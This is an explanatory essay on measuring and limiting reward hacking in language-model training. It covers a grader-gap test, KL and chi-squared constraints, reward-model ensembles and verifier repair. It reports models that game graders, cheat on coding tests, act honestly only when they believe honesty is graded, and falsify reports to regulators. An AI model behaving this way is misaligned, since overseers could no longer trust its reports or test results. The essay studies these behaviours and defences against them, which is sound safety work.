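The late checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. It became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though its developers supposedly preferred a finished task. The pattern also appeared in a second scenario, where the model could falsify reports to regulators. A good score on an honesty test would therefore be weak evidence of how this checkpoint behaves when it thinks nobody is grading honesty.

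To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target each time. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training and the original model's bias.

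They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average grader gap on one style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, which suggests that learning to cheat had made them more responsive to graders in general.

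### Objections to the test

Højmark and colleagues raise several objections to their own work. They had to adjust the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that it hadn't adopted the beliefs. The invented documents might also change the model in unintended ways. Differences in how convincing the documents are could favour one party, although this wouldn't explain why the gap grows between checkpoints trained on the same documents. Most of the tasks were short, and the evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking comes from one training run.

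The method's training on fake documents might also fail on more capable models, which may notice that the information is false. A commenter who appears to be one of the researchers raises this possibility in the online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, and adds that even current models could probably be trained to notice. Another commenter points out that the study measures behaviour and doesn't look inside the network for a representation of the grader.

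Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which appeared before the test, argues that focusing on AIs that care about reward in particular misses similar motivations that are at least about as plausible. The test can't distinguish between these motivations. A model that wants approval as an end goal and one that seeks approval to avoid being changed would both show a grader gap, but they might behave very differently once nobody could change them.

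These objections matter more for judging a single model than for comparing checkpoints. The rise in the grader gap during o3's training is good evidence about that run, but it doesn't show how the released o3 behaves, because the checkpoints had no safety training. The test can indicate how much a model would change its behaviour to exploit a verifier's mistakes, but it can't find those mistakes.

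### Staying close to the starting policy

The impossibility result suggests judging a remedy by the information it adds. A KL penalty adds information about what the starting policy did, which is useful if the starting policy rarely exploits the proxy.

With a reward of 1 or 0, the ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor. In the earlier example, a trick that always passes makes up 0.1% of the starting policy's responses and honest solutions make up 20%. The trick therefore accounts for about 0.5% of accepted responses, and under the ideal policy that share stays the same however much the pass rate rises.

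A real model may be unable to produce honest solutions on demand. If it can learn to solve at most 60% of the problems, it has to give up reward to avoid the trick. Always using the trick earns 1 and has a KL divergence of log(1/0.001), or 6.9. Solving 60% honestly earns 0.6 and can have a KL divergence of only 0.38. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, the honest policy scores 0.56 after the penalty and the trick scores 0.31. With β at 0.05, the honest policy scores 0.58 and the trick scores 0.65. The two score equally at a β of about 0.06.

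On a harder task, where honest training could raise the success rate only from 1% to 5%, the trick would beat honest training at any β below about 0.14. Developers therefore need the strongest penalty where the model has the most to learn, but a strong penalty also slows honest learning.

Moya and colleagues give a general limit on how much the probability of an accepted error can change. If the KL divergence from the starting policy is K, the change is at most √(K/2). A divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most 10 percentage points, but at 2 or more the limit rules nothing out. In the gold-model experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the true score at a given distance from the starting policy. With heavy-tailed errors, even a tiny divergence can allow an arbitrarily high proxy reward.

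### Limiting where the policy goes

A KL penalty on actions has a further weakness in tasks with many steps, because one changed action can lead somewhere entirely different. For example, a boat's starting policy might turn into a lagoon in 1% of races and then stay there, while a new policy always turns in but otherwise acts the same. The KL divergence between them is log 100, or about 4.6, for the whole race, which is only about 0.005 per step if the race has a thousand steps. Yet the boat now spends nearly all its time in the lagoon, up from about 1%.

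Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore propose limiting the change in the occupancy measure, here the share of time spent on each action in each state. They measure the change with the *chi-squared divergence*:

χ² = Σ (new share² / old share) − 1

In the lagoon example this is about 1/0.01 − 1 = 99. Like the Rényi divergence, it heavily penalises making rare behaviour common.

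A short calculation shows why this can protect the true reward. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward over what the starting policy does, and measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy. The true reward then consists of a part that follows the proxy and an unrelated remainder. In the worst case the new policy seeks out the places where the remainder is lowest, but how far it can do so depends on χ²:

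true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)

With r = 0.9, a proxy gain of 0.8 and χ² = 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.28 standard deviations. With the same r, a proxy gain of 3 and χ² = 99, the true reward could fall by as much as 1.6 standard deviations.

Laidlaw and colleagues report that this constraint reduced reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty in several realistic settings. The constraint depends on r, which nobody can estimate without some measurements of the true reward. If the estimate is too high, the guarantee fails.

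Even with the right r, the constraint treats a brilliant strategy that the starting policy rarely tries the same way as the lagoon exploit. It is also less useful for a language model that writes a single answer without tools. The states are then the text so far, so a KL penalty summed over the answer already limits how far the whole answer can change. The main difference is that the constraint measures that change more strictly.

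### Adding judges that make different mistakes

An ensemble of reward models adds information if its members make different mistakes. In the earlier example with 1,000 samples, where errors were as large as the true differences, the selected output had an average true value of 2.29. Averaging four reward models with independent errors raises that to 2.90. But if all four share half of their error variance, the average true value is only 2.54, and adding more such models cannot raise it above 2.65.

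Taking the lowest score in the ensemble is stricter, because an exploit must then get a high score from every model. If each of four models independently accepts one bad answer in ten, all four accept only one in ten thousand, but if they make the same mistakes, all four still accept one in ten.

Moya and colleagues cite two 2024 studies of reward model ensembles. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles help to limit overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the members can share the same errors. Shared errors are likely when the members learned from the same data and the same base model. Agreement among them is then weak evidence that an answer is good, especially after training has searched for answers that all of them score highly.

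### Checking on fresh cases

A check that is not used in training can provide new information about correctness. It might consist of hidden tests, new examples or an expert's review of randomly chosen responses.

The size of the random sample determines how early an exploit can be caught. In the example above, where errors are 0.5% of accepted responses, a sample of 50 contains no error 78% of the time, and a sample of 300 contains none 22% of the time. Once the exploit makes up half of the accepted responses, a sample of 10 will almost certainly include it. Small checks repeated throughout training can therefore catch an exploit while it grows, provided that the person or program checking recognises it.

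A single overall score can still hide the problem. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on real access policies that none of the models had seen. The model that had learned padding got the highest F1, 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the models trained on the exact score, although the differences were within the margin of error. It cited nearly every relevant feature, with a recall of 0.965, but its precision of 0.702 was tied for the lowest. F1 had revealed the padding in training, but on these policies the padding became visible when precision and recall were reported separately.

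Held-out checks also become less reliable with repeated use. Developers who keep choosing the checkpoint that does best on a check are optimising against it, though far more weakly than training would. A model that recognises the check may behave well only there, which is the risk the grader gap is meant to measure.

### Repairing the verifier

Early stopping and inoculation prompting can limit the harm from a flawed verifier, but they leave the flaw in place. Once the exploit is known, the most direct remedy is to repair the verifier, which removes the reward for the exploit. The recall-only verifier's main fault was ignoring precision. Training on it ended with a true score of 0.692, while training on the exact score, which includes precision, averaged 0.871 from the same start. The Qwen team's monitor and the stronger rubric verifier also improved real performance.

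Arunkumar and colleagues advise developers choosing between imperfect verifiers to prefer one that scores too low. This makes a misleading success less likely, but it doesn't necessarily produce a better policy. Models trained with their noisy, pessimistic verifiers fell about as far short of the exact-score runs as those trained with the sufficiency verifier. Rejecting too many good answers also makes rewards rarer on hard tasks, where the model already gets little signal.

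A repair covers only the exploits that people have found, so repairs have to continue as the policy changes, as the Qwen team's did. A repair may also improve the scores more than it changes the model. Højmark and colleagues suspect that a reward-seeking model penalised for cheating may learn only that graders now check for it. Its cheating rate would then drop wherever it predicts such a check, but its behaviour elsewhere could stay the same. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* lists whether reward-seeking models are harder to align as an open question. Measuring the grader gap before and after a repair could show whether the repair changed more than the model's predictions about the grader.
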